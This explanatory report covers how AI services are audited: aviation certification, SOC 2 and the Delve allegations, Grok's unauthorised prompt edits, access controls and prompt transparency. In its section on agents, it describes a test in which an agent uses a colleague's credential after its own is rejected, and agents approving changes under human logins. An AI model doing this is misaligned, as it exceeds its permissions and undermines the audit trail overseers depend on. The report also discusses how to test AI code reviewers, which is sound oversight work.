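
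For aircraft, engineers therefore have to establish the limits within which a model works and identify the situations where its confidence falls, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. This suits a system that recognises runways but is much harder for a chatbot, whose users can type anything.

### A fault can be traced to a component

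Anthropic's two postmortems support this assumption. The engineers traced the six problems to a router, a server setting, a compiler, a default value, session-handling code and a line in a system prompt, and none to the model's weights.

But the tracing was incomplete. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. The length limits caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, so no single line was wholly responsible. The engineers found this by ablation, removing lines and measuring the effect.

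Controlled comparison of this sort is also the main substitute for finding a faulty line of code when the fault is in the model's weights. If a model gives the wrong dose for one drug, the developer can retrain it, change its instructions or add a filter, then measure the answers again. This may remove the error without explaining it, which gives a checker less reason to believe that similar errors are gone.

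### A finding stays valid until a recorded change

All six of Anthropic's problems began with a change to its systems on a known date, so a record of changes is still useful. But it helps only if its readers recognise which changes matter, and nobody at Anthropic expected the load-balancing change of 29 August to affect the quality of answers.

Other changes are never recorded. Batch sizes rise and fall with traffic, and the compiler fault appeared only at certain sizes. Users also start asking about new subjects. A finding about a served model should therefore have an expiry date, with regular measurements until then. Anthropic now plans trial periods, broader evaluations and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less capable. These precautions are sensible, but they would not have covered a change that looked as harmless as the one of 29 August.

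### Where the old methods still apply

Gateways, permission checks and log collectors are ordinary programs. A rule such as "Only the staff on this list may open this conversation" is a complete requirement, and a checker can trace it to the code that enforces it. The permission check should give the same account the same result every time, a few tests can cover its branches, and a failure has a specific location. A company therefore cannot blame a missing log entry or an unauthorised reader on the unpredictability of AI.

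The same applies to much of the software that runs the model. Anthropic's routing rule was conventional enough for a checker to test without judging any of the model's answers, and Qin and colleagues used formal logic to prove properties of their scheduler and memory management. The 2025 faults all arose in conventional software. The learned model mainly made them hard to see, which is a reason to check the conventional parts more thoroughly.

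Conventional methods do not apply to the model itself, to safety filters trained on data or to AI systems that monitor other systems. A checker can still use them to confirm that every request passes through a safety filter and that the filter's threshold is set correctly, but how well the filter recognises dangerous requests is a statistical question.

AI monitors need to be tested in the same way. Anthropic uses Claude to review changes to its code, and after the 2026 incident it reran the reviewer on the faulty changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug that had made Claude forgetful when it was given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 missed it. In either case, Anthropic could have truthfully said that an AI had reviewed the change. One bug that the engineers already knew about shows very little about how often such a reviewer catches faults. To measure that, a checker would have to plant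 many faults and count how many the reviewer finds.

### How aviation handles learned components

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out what a new standard would need. The committee has since drafted one, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

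The draft treats a model and the data processing around it as a single unit, and sets requirements for its performance and data quality. It also avoids some of the difficulties above by restricting what engineers may build. SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first edition to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and the model must stop learning once it is in service. Engineers may not use the standard for functions at the two most demanding of aviation's five assurance levels, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A typical chatbot would not qualify, if only because its makers usually train it partly by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), which the committee has left for a second edition.

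Even this narrow standard has taken years. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, while EUROCAE has listed a target of 31 December 2026.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, is writing its own rules for AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it published its first proposal in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the public comments by September 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA plans a second one adapting the rules to particular areas of aviation. Its latest concept paper, from June 2026, extends the work to reinforcement learning and advanced automation. The programme for its September conference listed large language models as a research topic.

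## SOC 2 reports and the Delve affair

Access permissions, change approvals and logs are conventional parts of an AI service, and older methods of checking still work for them. Many software companies already pay accountants to do this checking. In the United States, the accountants usually produce a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which follows standards set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* traces these reports to 2011 and calls them "a badge of trust", but warns that they may lose that standing because of a rush for volume.

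### Who writes a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 auditor examines controls, which are procedures or mechanisms meant to prevent or detect failures. One example is a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to a system prompt.

The audited company writes a large part of a SOC 2 report. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the pseudonymous post that began the affair, explains who is supposed to write each part. The company describes its products, suppliers and security measures, and its management signs a statement that the description is accurate. The company also lists its controls, often with help from a consultant or compliance software. The auditor, who must be a licensed accountant, designs the tests, records the results and writes the opinion.

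The AICPA publishes the SOC 2 criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is standard, and the company chooses whether to add the others. Processing integrity covers whether a system does its work completely, accurately and as authorised. It is the category most relevant to whether customers get the model they selected, but a developer can leave it out.

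Reports come in two types. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. For the system-prompt rule, a Type I auditor would confirm that the rule exists and that the release software enforces it on the chosen day. A Type II auditor would take changes from the whole period and check whether a second engineer approved each one.

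### How auditors test access, changes and logs

Suppose a developer promises that managers review every employee's access four times a year. The auditor might pick two of the four reviews, compare the list the managers used with the accounts on the live system, and confirm that anyone the managers removed from the list lost access. The auditor also takes the names of former employees from personnel records and compares the date each person left with the date their account was closed.

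For change approvals, the auditor obtains a list of all changes in the period and checks a sample. Each should have a reviewer other than its author and an approval dated before the release. Log retention depends on a setting, such as one that keeps entries for a year, so the auditor can instead read the setting on the live system and retrieve an old entry to confirm that it works. This shows that the company keeps what it records, but it doesn't establish log completeness, the property that the company recorded every event it should have.

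The list an auditor samples from matters as much as which items the auditor picks. An engineer who changes a live server by hand may never open a ticket, so an auditor who samples from the ticket system will miss that change. A careful auditor samples from the servers' own deployment records and checks that each change was approved.

### What 25 samples can show

Auditors often test 25 instances of a control that operates many times a day. If the control fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance that 25 random instances include at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent. The auditor would need to test 299 instances to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

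A clean result is therefore weak evidence. An auditor who tests 25 random samples and finds no failures can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 11 per cent. Such a test can expose a company that routinely ignores its own rules, but it is very unlikely to catch a single deliberate act. If a developer made 2,000 changes in the period and one was an insider's unapproved edit, a sample of 25 would have a 1.25 per cent chance of including it.

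Sampling made sense when an auditor had to pull paper files from a cabinet. Software can compare all 2,000 changes with the record of approvals, which removes sampling error, and this is the legitimate argument for automated compliance tools. The auditor then has to test the tool and still has to confirm that the list of changes is complete.

### What the opinion leaves out

A clean Type II opinion means the auditor judged that the company described its system fairly and that its controls were suitably designed and worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it kept its commitments under the chosen criteria. An auditor who finds a few failures lists them with the test results and may still give a clean opinion, so a customer who reads only the opinion can miss the failures.

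Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises companies that rely on such reports to ask which systems the report covers, when the testing took place and what has changed since. The first question is awkward for AI services because a developer that rents servers from a cloud provider can exclude the provider's controls from its own report and refer customers to the provider's report. The network and chips used to serve the model may then fall under a different audit, with a different scope and period.

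The auditor also gives no opinion on whether the model's answers are right or whether its safety filters recognise dangerous requests. Even where it applies, the audit mostly checks procedure. Anthropic's load-balancing change of 29 August 2025, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers, would have passed a test of change approval if a colleague had approved it.

### ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and FedRAMP

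AI developers also buy certificates under two international standards. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security, and ISO 42001, published in December 2023, covers how it manages AI. FedRAMP is the US government's scheme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who vets the checkers | Who pays the checkers | Main evidence | What outsiders can see |
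|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | AICPA | State licensing boards, and other accounting firms through peer review | The audited company | Tests of the company's listed controls, on one date or over a period | Usually the full report, but only under a confidentiality agreement |
| ISO 27001 | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | National accreditation bodies | The audited company | Risk assessments, policies, interviews and samples of records, with yearly follow-up audits | The certificate and its scope; the audit report stays private |
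| ISO 42001 | ISO and IEC | National accreditation bodies | The audited company | The same methods, applied to AI risks, impact assessments and responsibilities | The certificate and its scope; the audit report stays private |
| FedRAMP | The US government, using security controls from its standards institute, NIST | An accreditation body that works with the government | Usually the cloud provider | A detailed security plan, technical tests and continuing reports after approval | A public listing; agencies can see the security file |

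An ISO 42001 certificate applies to a company's management system, though it is easy to misread as a certificate for a model. The certifier checks that the company has a process for identifying and treating the risks of its AI, but a company can run that process properly and still release a poor model.

FedRAMP differs from the other schemes because the federal agency that will use the service decides whether to accept the risk, so it has its own reason to read the file closely. The cloud provider still normally hires the assessor.

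The leading developers hold several of these certificates and reports. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited ISO 42001 certificate, and it also offers business customers an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report. OpenAI has had a SOC 2 Type II audit of its API and the business editions of ChatGPT. Neither company's report necessarily covers free consumer accounts. In 2025, US agencies could use Claude at FedRAMP's High level through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but those approvals covered the cloud services, not Anthropic's own website. Scopes change between audits, so only the current scope statement establishes what a certificate covers.

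### The accusations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build the company, which reached a valuation of $300 million.

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred of Delve's customers to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. The dispute became public with a post by DeepDelver, which Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* dates to 18 March 2026. DeepDelver claims to work for one of the customers and to have compared notes with people at others.

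The central accusation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and willing audit firms signed them. DeepDelver analysed 494 SOC 2 reports from the leak and found an identical sentence about security software in 493 of them. Some drafts contained the auditor's test results and verdict before the customer had filled in a description of its business.

In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor was unable to test the same four controls, for the same reasons. For example, no company had suffered a security incident, and none had lost a customer. The same word was missing from one of these conclusions in every report. If each company independently had a 95 per cent chance of losing no customer in the period, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be about two in a million. The files included test entries and some duplicates, so the number of companies was somewhat lower, but coincidence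 remains a poor explanation.

DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and marked staff as having completed training and background checks when they had not. Another customer's report was presented as covering all five categories of criteria, though the auditor had tested only security.

IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that, if the accusations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that do not reflect real testing.

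### Delve's replies, and what is established

Delve denied the accusations on 20 March. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors issue all final reports, that customers can bring their own auditor, and that similar wording is expected when many companies adopt the same set of controls. It describes the board minutes and policies as templates for customers to adapt.

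Delve's reply about templates may well explain why companies that adopt the same control describe it in the same words, but identical test results are much harder to explain. By Delve's own account, the customer receives a draft report before the auditor tests the controls. If the drafts already contained test results, somebody had written them before the tests. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports that customers had published and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature, which suggests that auditors did not replace the text later.

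A second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. In it, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting automation that touched auditors' work, and offering free repeat audits. Kaushik also accused an attacker of buying Delve's product under false pretences, stealing data and using it in a smear campaign. In a video on 3 April, the founders denied that the source was a whistleblower.

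Both sides agree that the spreadsheet was real and that Delve gave customers draft reports. Delve has admitted that it fell short but has not admitted fraud. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". None of this proves that Delve or the auditors knowingly falsified anything, and Corporate Compliance Insights stressed in its criticism of SOC 2 that the allegations remained unproven. How the data leaked has little bearing on whether the reports were sound, because a stolen document can still be genuine.

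### LiteLLM and other AI customers

The Delve customer that matters most for AI services is LiteLLM, whose gateway gives developers one interface to more than 100 models. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. DeepDelver also names Lovable, which builds software from written requests; Bland, a telephone-agent company; and Browser Use, whose software lets AI agents operate a web browser. DeepDelver concedes that a different, better-regarded firm audited Lovable, but argues that Delve's poor material affected that report too. Being named is not evidence that a company's security was bad.

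LiteLLM's connection with Delve drew attention because of an attack the same month. On 24 March, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM's software that stole passwords and access keys. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM traced the breach to a compromised security scanner in the system it uses to build and release its software.

Nobody has shown that a better audit would have prevented this. An auditor might have objected to how LiteLLM stored its release credentials, but only if the controls being tested covered credential storage. That month, LiteLLM also disclosed a fault that could leave customers' access keys readable in its logs. An auditor who tested only whether the company kept its logs for the promised time would have passed those logs.

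LiteLLM had hired Delve for two certifications, according to Digital Today, and LiteLLM's technology chief said the company would choose its own auditor. Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would repeat its SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 audits using Vanta, a rival of Delve. The SOC 2 audit is complete, according to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. LiteLLM's release system published another malicious version on 21 October 2026.

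### The audited company pays

Under SOC 2, the company that wants a favorable report chooses and pays the auditor. A strict auditor costs more, takes longer and may report problems, so a company that only needs a document to close a sale has reason to choose a more lenient one. The customers who rely on the report could press for stricter audits, but they did not commission it and cannot watch the work.

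According to DeepDelver, an anonymous customer, Delve first asked for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a promised security test. DeepDelver's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and kept quiet when those policies led to false answers to a buyer's questions. Several large buyers never looked at the report. A director of one of the accused audit firms later offered both audits for less than $2,000 in total. These claims come from a single anonymous source, but the parts that embarrass the author are among the more credible.

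Audit firms can also depend on compliance platforms for business. A firm that gets hundreds of clients through one platform can survive losing any one client, but perhaps not the platform. This is worse than the ordinary conflict of interest because the platform has usually promised those clients a quick and easy result.

Better evidence that these incentives matter comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which economists led by Esther Duflo published in 2013. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment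 changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a company's access reviews.

Accountants answer the charge that clients get the result they pay for by pointing to the safeguards on auditors, who need a licence, must be independent "in fact and appearance", undergo peer review and can be sued. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* reports the AICPA's view that people who sign as accountants without a licence may be breaking state law. A licensed firm could lose its business over a bad audit, which deters misconduct if someone is likely to discover it.

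Peer review is supposed to check auditors' work by having another accounting firm periodically examine a sample of their engagements. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) searched 24,041 AICPA peer-review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. His employer sells compliance software, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA is now watching firms that produce SOC 2 reports in high volume through outside platforms. The AICPA has warned of engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, which is the pattern DeepDelver claims to have found.

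That is the right thing to look for, and a reviewer who compared twenty of the leaked reports would almost certainly have noticed it. But the reviewed firm normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so peer review has the same conflict of interest as the audits themselves. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Oliver, who had not verified the accusations himself, blames the profession for letting SOC 2 become "a checkbox exercise". Some proposals for AI audits would add a separate supervisor for the auditors. The question of who pays also arises for evaluators who work inside AI laboratories.

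Auditors' liability offers less protection than it seems to the people who most need it. SOC 2 auditors restrict their reports to specified kinds of reader, such as the audited company's business customers, and a member of the public harmed by a leak would usually struggle to sue the auditor. Mondaq notes that organisations that relied on a flawed report may end up liable themselves. A hospital that buys a chatbot for its nurses therefore has good reason to read the test results and ask who chose the auditor.

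## Grok's unauthorised prompt changes and control over access

A rule that a second engineer must approve every change to a system prompt only works if nobody can bypass it. In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, admitted that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the prompt of Grok, its chatbot on Musk's social network X. xAI had already blamed an employee for an unapproved change in February. A third incident, in July, had a different cause.

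### What happened to Grok in 2025

In February, users reading Grok 3's system prompt, which xAI let them see, found a new instruction to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

VentureBeat reported that a former xAI engineer then publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. It matters to an auditor whether nobody had to approve the change or reviewers looked at the line and let it through, because the first would be a missing control and the second a control that failed.

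For several hours in May, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions, and users noticed at once. In a statement published by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had bypassed its review process to make a change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. As heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out, xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had been able to change the prompt or why the company had not noticed at first.

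xAI did not describe the July change as unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code behind Grok's account on X brought back a set of discarded instructions. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. xAI used ablation, as Anthropic later did, to find the instructions responsible. One of them, in the statement that Willison reproduces, told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

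The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI says it noticed the problem that morning. If that means morning in Pacific time, xAI took at least three hours to disable the bot, which is slow for a company that had promised round-the-clock monitoring less than two months earlier.

### What outsiders have checked

Publishing the prompts let outsiders follow some changes. When users found that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI changed the prompt and posted the new version, and Willison could identify the relevant line. But he noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness appears nowhere in the published history. He called xAI's manual process inadequate and suggested that the repository should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

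According to its list of public repositories, xAI last updated the repository of Grok's prompts on 18 November 2025, though it updated other repositories as late as September 2026. It seems much more likely that xAI stopped publishing changes to the prompts than that it left them unchanged for ten months.

Tests of Grok's answers also suggest changes that xAI did not document. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked several chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Around the start of November 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92. About a week later they had settled at an average of 71, while the average through the API, the interface for programmers, stayed at 24.8. Musk had just reposted a message about an update to Grok's prompts, but xAI published no explanation.

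In late November a newer version, Grok 4.1 Fast, gave an average rating of 71.7 on the web. By mid-February, 13 of 15 web answers from the version with the same name were zero, while the API still gave 75. Something in the web service, not necessarily the prompt, had changed or broken after the last recorded update to the public prompts.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that answers alone cannot show whether software has adjusted a model's scores. Suppose a model would recommend brand A with probability 0.2, and the company wants 0.4. Software can produce exactly that probability by adding log(0.4/0.2) to the model's raw score for A and log(0.6/0.8) to the score for every alternative. A different model could give the same probabilities without any adjustment, and an outsider who sees only the answers could not tell the two apart.

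The New York Times instead ran Grok with its historical prompts on 41 political questions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper found that xAI had repeatedly adjusted the public version to favour conservative positions, sometimes directly after Musk complained. This method measures how a prompt changes the model's answers, but it cannot establish that the live service used that prompt on a given day.

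The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits xAI with publishing its prompts and found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. It did not test whether the published prompts were the ones xAI was using. No outsider appears to have published a test of xAI's other two promises, the stricter review and the monitoring team.

The closest thing to an outside inspection is an audit of a related system, the one that chooses which posts people see on X. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X has published for this system. They worked backwards from the user's timeline and found 13 places where the running system depends on something X has not released. X now uses Grok to label and rank posts, and the prompts for this are among the unreleased parts. The European Commission has opened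 a formal investigation into Grok and may have obtained more information privately.

### What access control has to cover

Access control determines who can read, change or run each part of a system. All three Grok episodes involved the prompt, but a person could also alter a service through other parts of the system.

| What needs protection | What someone with too much access could do | A route that is easy to overlook |
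|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy them, or replace the tested model with another | Backup copies, and the program accounts that load weights onto servers |
| System prompts | Change what the service tells every user | Old instructions left in the code, as in July |
| Filter thresholds | Let dangerous requests through while the filter still appears to be on | Experiments that apply to only some users |
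| Routing rules | Send chosen customers to a weaker or untested model | Load-balancing settings |
| Logs | Read private conversations or delete evidence | Administrators who can change both the system and the record of changes |
| AI agents' credentials | Do whatever the credential permits, very quickly | Passwords and keys stored in files that an agent can read |

Permission to read and permission to change should be separate. An engineer who investigates complaints may need to read a conversation like the nurse's, but doesn't need permission to edit it.

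### Four controls and how to test them

Least privilege means that each person and program gets only the access its work requires. As of May 2024, only the staff responsible for running a Google service could deploy software under its identity, according to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*. An auditor should get the permission list from the live system, including groups and program accounts, and ask why each entry is there. The auditor should also sample past access reviews, as a SOC 2 auditor does, to see whether managers keep the list up to date. The auditor should then log in as an engineer whose work doesn't involve the prompt and try to change it, both in the repository and in the file or database that the live service reads. The second attempt is more revealing, because anyone who can write to the live copy can bypass the repository.

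Two-person approval requires someone other than the author to accept a change. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, cites a contractor for the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap who diverted money with a malicious change that a second reviewer might have caught. To test the control, an auditor tries to release a harmless change with no approval, then with only the author's approval, and then with edits made after a colleague approved it. The release software should block all three attempts.

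This shows that a second person has to approve a change, but not that they read it. With management's consent, the auditor can also submit a change that any attentive reviewer would reject, such as an instruction to ignore criticism of the company's owner, and see whether the reviewer approves it.

Signed configuration lets a company check that what runs is what people approved. Google's build system issues a signed certificate recording which source files went into a program. Before the program starts, another system checks the certificate against the rules for that service. If the certificate does not meet them, the system refuses to start the program, even when the person deploying it has permission to do so. Settings go through the same review as code because a setting can change what reviewed code does. Bekavac and Mayer found a factor in X's code that lowers the ranking of posts from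 accounts the viewer does not follow. The default is 0.75, but X can override it outside the code, so a reader of the code does not know which value applies.

To test this control, the auditor changes one character of an approved prompt and tries to deploy it. The auditor also picks live servers at random and compares what they have loaded with the signed record. Google repeats its own check on running programs at least once a day. But Google allows looser rules for services that do not handle sensitive data, and uses substitutes for human review in some machine-learning work. A developer that copied Google's system would have to state that prompts and filter thresholds fall under the strict rules.

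Break-glass access lets staff bypass the normal checks in an emergency. Without it, a broken approval system could keep engineers from repairing a broken service. Google requires engineers who use it to give a reason, saves a copy of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. An auditor can ask for a drill, measure how long the alert takes, and check that the emergency permission expires afterwards. The auditor should also list every release in the period that lacked normal approval and look for a matching emergency record, because a release with neither means that someone bypassed both processes.

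These controls protect a company from its employees and from intruders, but they do much less to protect the public if the company itself acts badly. SLSA states that it offers no solution for closed-source software from a malicious producer. If xAI's management had approved the February instruction about Musk and Trump, the change could have passed all of these checks.

### Linking the published prompt to the live one

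A public repository would at least expose such an approved change, if it contains the prompt the service uses. Publishing a repository doesn't guarantee this, because a company can edit the live prompt and forget to publish the edit, or publish one prompt and use another.

A developer can also publish only part of a prompt. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared five prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Most of the extra text described tools and how to use them. Nobody has verified the leaked versions, but in four of the five pairs they contained at least three-quarters of the published wording, so they are unlikely to be entirely invented. Omitting the tool instructions may be harmless, but readers cannot judge whether it is from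 the published prompt alone.

Asking the chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable check either. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, it replied that it could not show it. Willison first took this for deliberate secrecy, then added that it might be a display fault. He also noted that when Grok 4 Heavy did seem to reveal its prompt, it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search.

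To link the published prompt more closely to the one in use, the company's software should publish and deploy the prompt in a single step from the same signed file, so that no employee has to remember to copy it. The server should then compute a fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It must compute this from the final text that reaches the model. In July, old instructions entered through the surrounding code, so a fingerprint of the stored prompt file could have been correct even though Grok received different text.

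The company would add each fingerprint to a transparency log, from which it could not remove entries unnoticed. xAI publishes its prompts as templates with blanks for details that vary, so a checker would also need the values that filled the blanks in a particular request. The checker could then rebuild the text, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the log.

Someone still has to confirm that the server reported the fingerprint of the text it used. An auditor with access to the live machines can check this on the day of a visit, and remote attestation can extend the check to other days. A signature on each answer is not enough. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed records connecting a request to its response, explicitly does not claim to prove that there are no hidden prompts.

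### Agents that use employees' credentials

These controls all depend on knowing who did what. AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks such as writing and releasing code, make this harder when they work under the login of the employee who started them. If an engineer's login is used to change a routing rule, the log entry will be the same whether she typed the change, approved one that an agent had written, or was asleep while the agent did everything.

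The effect on two-person approval is worse. If an agent under Priya's login writes the change and an agent under a colleague's login approves it, the record lists two people, though perhaps neither has read the change. Agents running on the same model may also miss the same problems.

An agent may also use a credential that nobody gave it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a test for this. The tester asks an agent to submit finished code under deadline pressure, then simulates an error rejecting the agent's own credential over security concerns. A colleague's working credential sits in a nearby file with a realistic name, and the tester never hints that it is there. The agent passes if it stops and asks for help. If it uses the colleague's credential, the code is submitted and logged under the name of someone who had nothing to do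 with it.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020 that predates these agents, provides part of the remedy. It distinguishes impersonation, in which a program becomes indistinguishable from the user, from delegation, in which the program keeps its own identity while acting for the user. With delegation, the company can identify both Priya and her agent in the log, give the agent fewer permissions than Priya has, and cut off the agent without locking her out.

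An auditor can test this by picking a day's changes and asking the company to show which agent or person wrote each one and which person approved it. The auditor can also have an agent try to approve a change as if it were a human reviewer. Requiring the reviewer to touch a physical security key would stop the agent from approving changes alone, though a reviewer could still touch the key without reading the change.

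## Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Readers of Grok's published prompts could not tell whether the live service used them. For years, inspectors in Banbury, Oxfordshire, likewise could not tell whether equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, used the source code they inspected. Their work is unusually well documented because an official board published a report on it every year from 2015 to 2021.

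### Why Britain wanted the centre, and who ran it

Huawei won a contract for part of a major upgrade of BT's network in the mid-2000s and later sold equipment to most of Britain's other large operators. The government wanted assurance that this did not threaten national security. Under arrangements agreed with the government in 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), whose staff look for weaknesses in the Huawei equipment that British operators use.

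Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid all its costs. But the staff's primary obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015). The managing director at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and three recruits who failed to get it in 2017 had to leave. At the end of 2019 the centre had 39 people.

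Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee warned of "Huawei effectively policing themselves", according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013). The UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) records that the committee wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff or, at a minimum, wanted stronger oversight. That review, by the National Security Adviser, left the staff employed by Huawei because this was the best way to keep complete access to the company's products, code and engineers. It recommended an oversight board instead.

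A GCHQ executive chaired the board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. The other members included the head of the centre, two more Huawei managers, government officials, and executives from BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say when members disagreed.

GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products mattered to national security, approved the yearly programme of work and reviewed the inspectors' competence. GCHQ also led the appointment of senior staff. The NCSC described the centre as belonging to Huawei and "directed by NCSC". Huawei employed the inspectors, as in internal verification, but an outside agency set their work, so the centre doesn't fit neatly into any of IEEE's five arrangements. From 2012 the centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the operators and Huawei at the same time. If a weakness was serious enough to affect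 the whole country, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details, and it did so in 2019.

### The yearly check on independence

Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work without interference from Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for the audit, although the board's chair and its Huawei deputy had to agree on the auditor. The auditors looked at budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning, reporting and cooperation from Huawei. They did not judge whether the inspectors were competent or whether the arrangement made sense.

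The audits' findings were mostly minor. The audit for 2019 found that Huawei had been late in meeting five of 30 requests for hardware and three of 27 for software. Huawei had also received three reports, all on low-impact issues, before the NCSC or the operators did. The centre then changed its software to prevent this, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*.

The following year's audit found that Huawei had been late in replacing the letter of authority under which the head of the centre managed its money, staff and purchasing. The previous letter had expired on 20 December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* also reports that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed. Neither problem seems to have done much damage, but both show that the centre's independence depended on Huawei's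 continued consent.

More importantly, the audits also missed that Huawei was giving the inspectors only part of its source code. This was happening in 2015, when the board reported that Ernst & Young had no major concerns.

### How to match source code to running software

Programmers write source code, which people can read. In a process called a build, a compiler and other tools turn it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. An inspector who reads the source code learns about the running equipment only if that exact code produced the equipment's binary.

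A reproducible build lets an outsider check this:

1. The manufacturer hands over all the source code for one release, including parts written by other companies.
2. It also hands over the build environment, meaning the exact versions and settings of the compiler and other tools.
3. Engineers remove anything that makes two builds of the same code differ. Common causes are a time stamp that the tools put in the file, and files left over from an earlier build.
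4. The inspector builds the software on a clean machine and computes a fingerprint of the result.
5. The inspector compares this with the fingerprint of the manufacturer's released binary. If they match, the code the inspector has read produces the release.
6. The inspector takes the binary from equipment in the network and checks that it is the same release.

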